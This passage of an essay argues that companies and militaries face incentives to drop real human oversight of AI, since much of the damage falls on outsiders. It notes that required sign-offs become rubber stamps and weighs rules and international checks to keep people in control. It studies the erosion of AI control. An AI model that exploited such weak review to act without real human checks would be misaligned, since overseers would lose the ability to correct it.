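However, the hospital may not bear the whole cost of a failure. If a failure would do $20 million of damage, $18 million of it to patients and other hospitals, the hospital counts only its own $2 million and removes the person working with the AI. With the most dangerous AI systems, nearly all of the damage could fall on people outside the company. Its managers might still keep people involved because they care about those outsiders, but they would give up money that a less careful rival keeps.

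A rule can solve this by putting every competitor under the same restriction, or by making companies pay for the harm they cause. But if the rule only requires a human in the loop, people would mostly sign off without real review. At the software company that doubled its output, people increasingly approved changes without comment. For people to keep real influence, the rule would have to require that someone who understands the work has the power and enough time to change it while it is under way. Inspectors would find that much harder to check than whether someone signed.

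One country's rules also don't bind other countries. The US military long insisted that people would decide when to use lethal force, but according to Gwern, Pentagon papers were by 2019 discussing weapons whose actions people could only audit afterwards. Gwern attributes the change to the wish to stay ahead of Russia and China. Countries could hold each other to a shared limit, but each would need a way to check that the others were complying.

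Such a rule would have the biggest drawbacks for urgent work, such as repairing security flaws. The drawbacks would be much smaller for choosing which powerful AI systems to build next, where a mistake might be impossible to undo.
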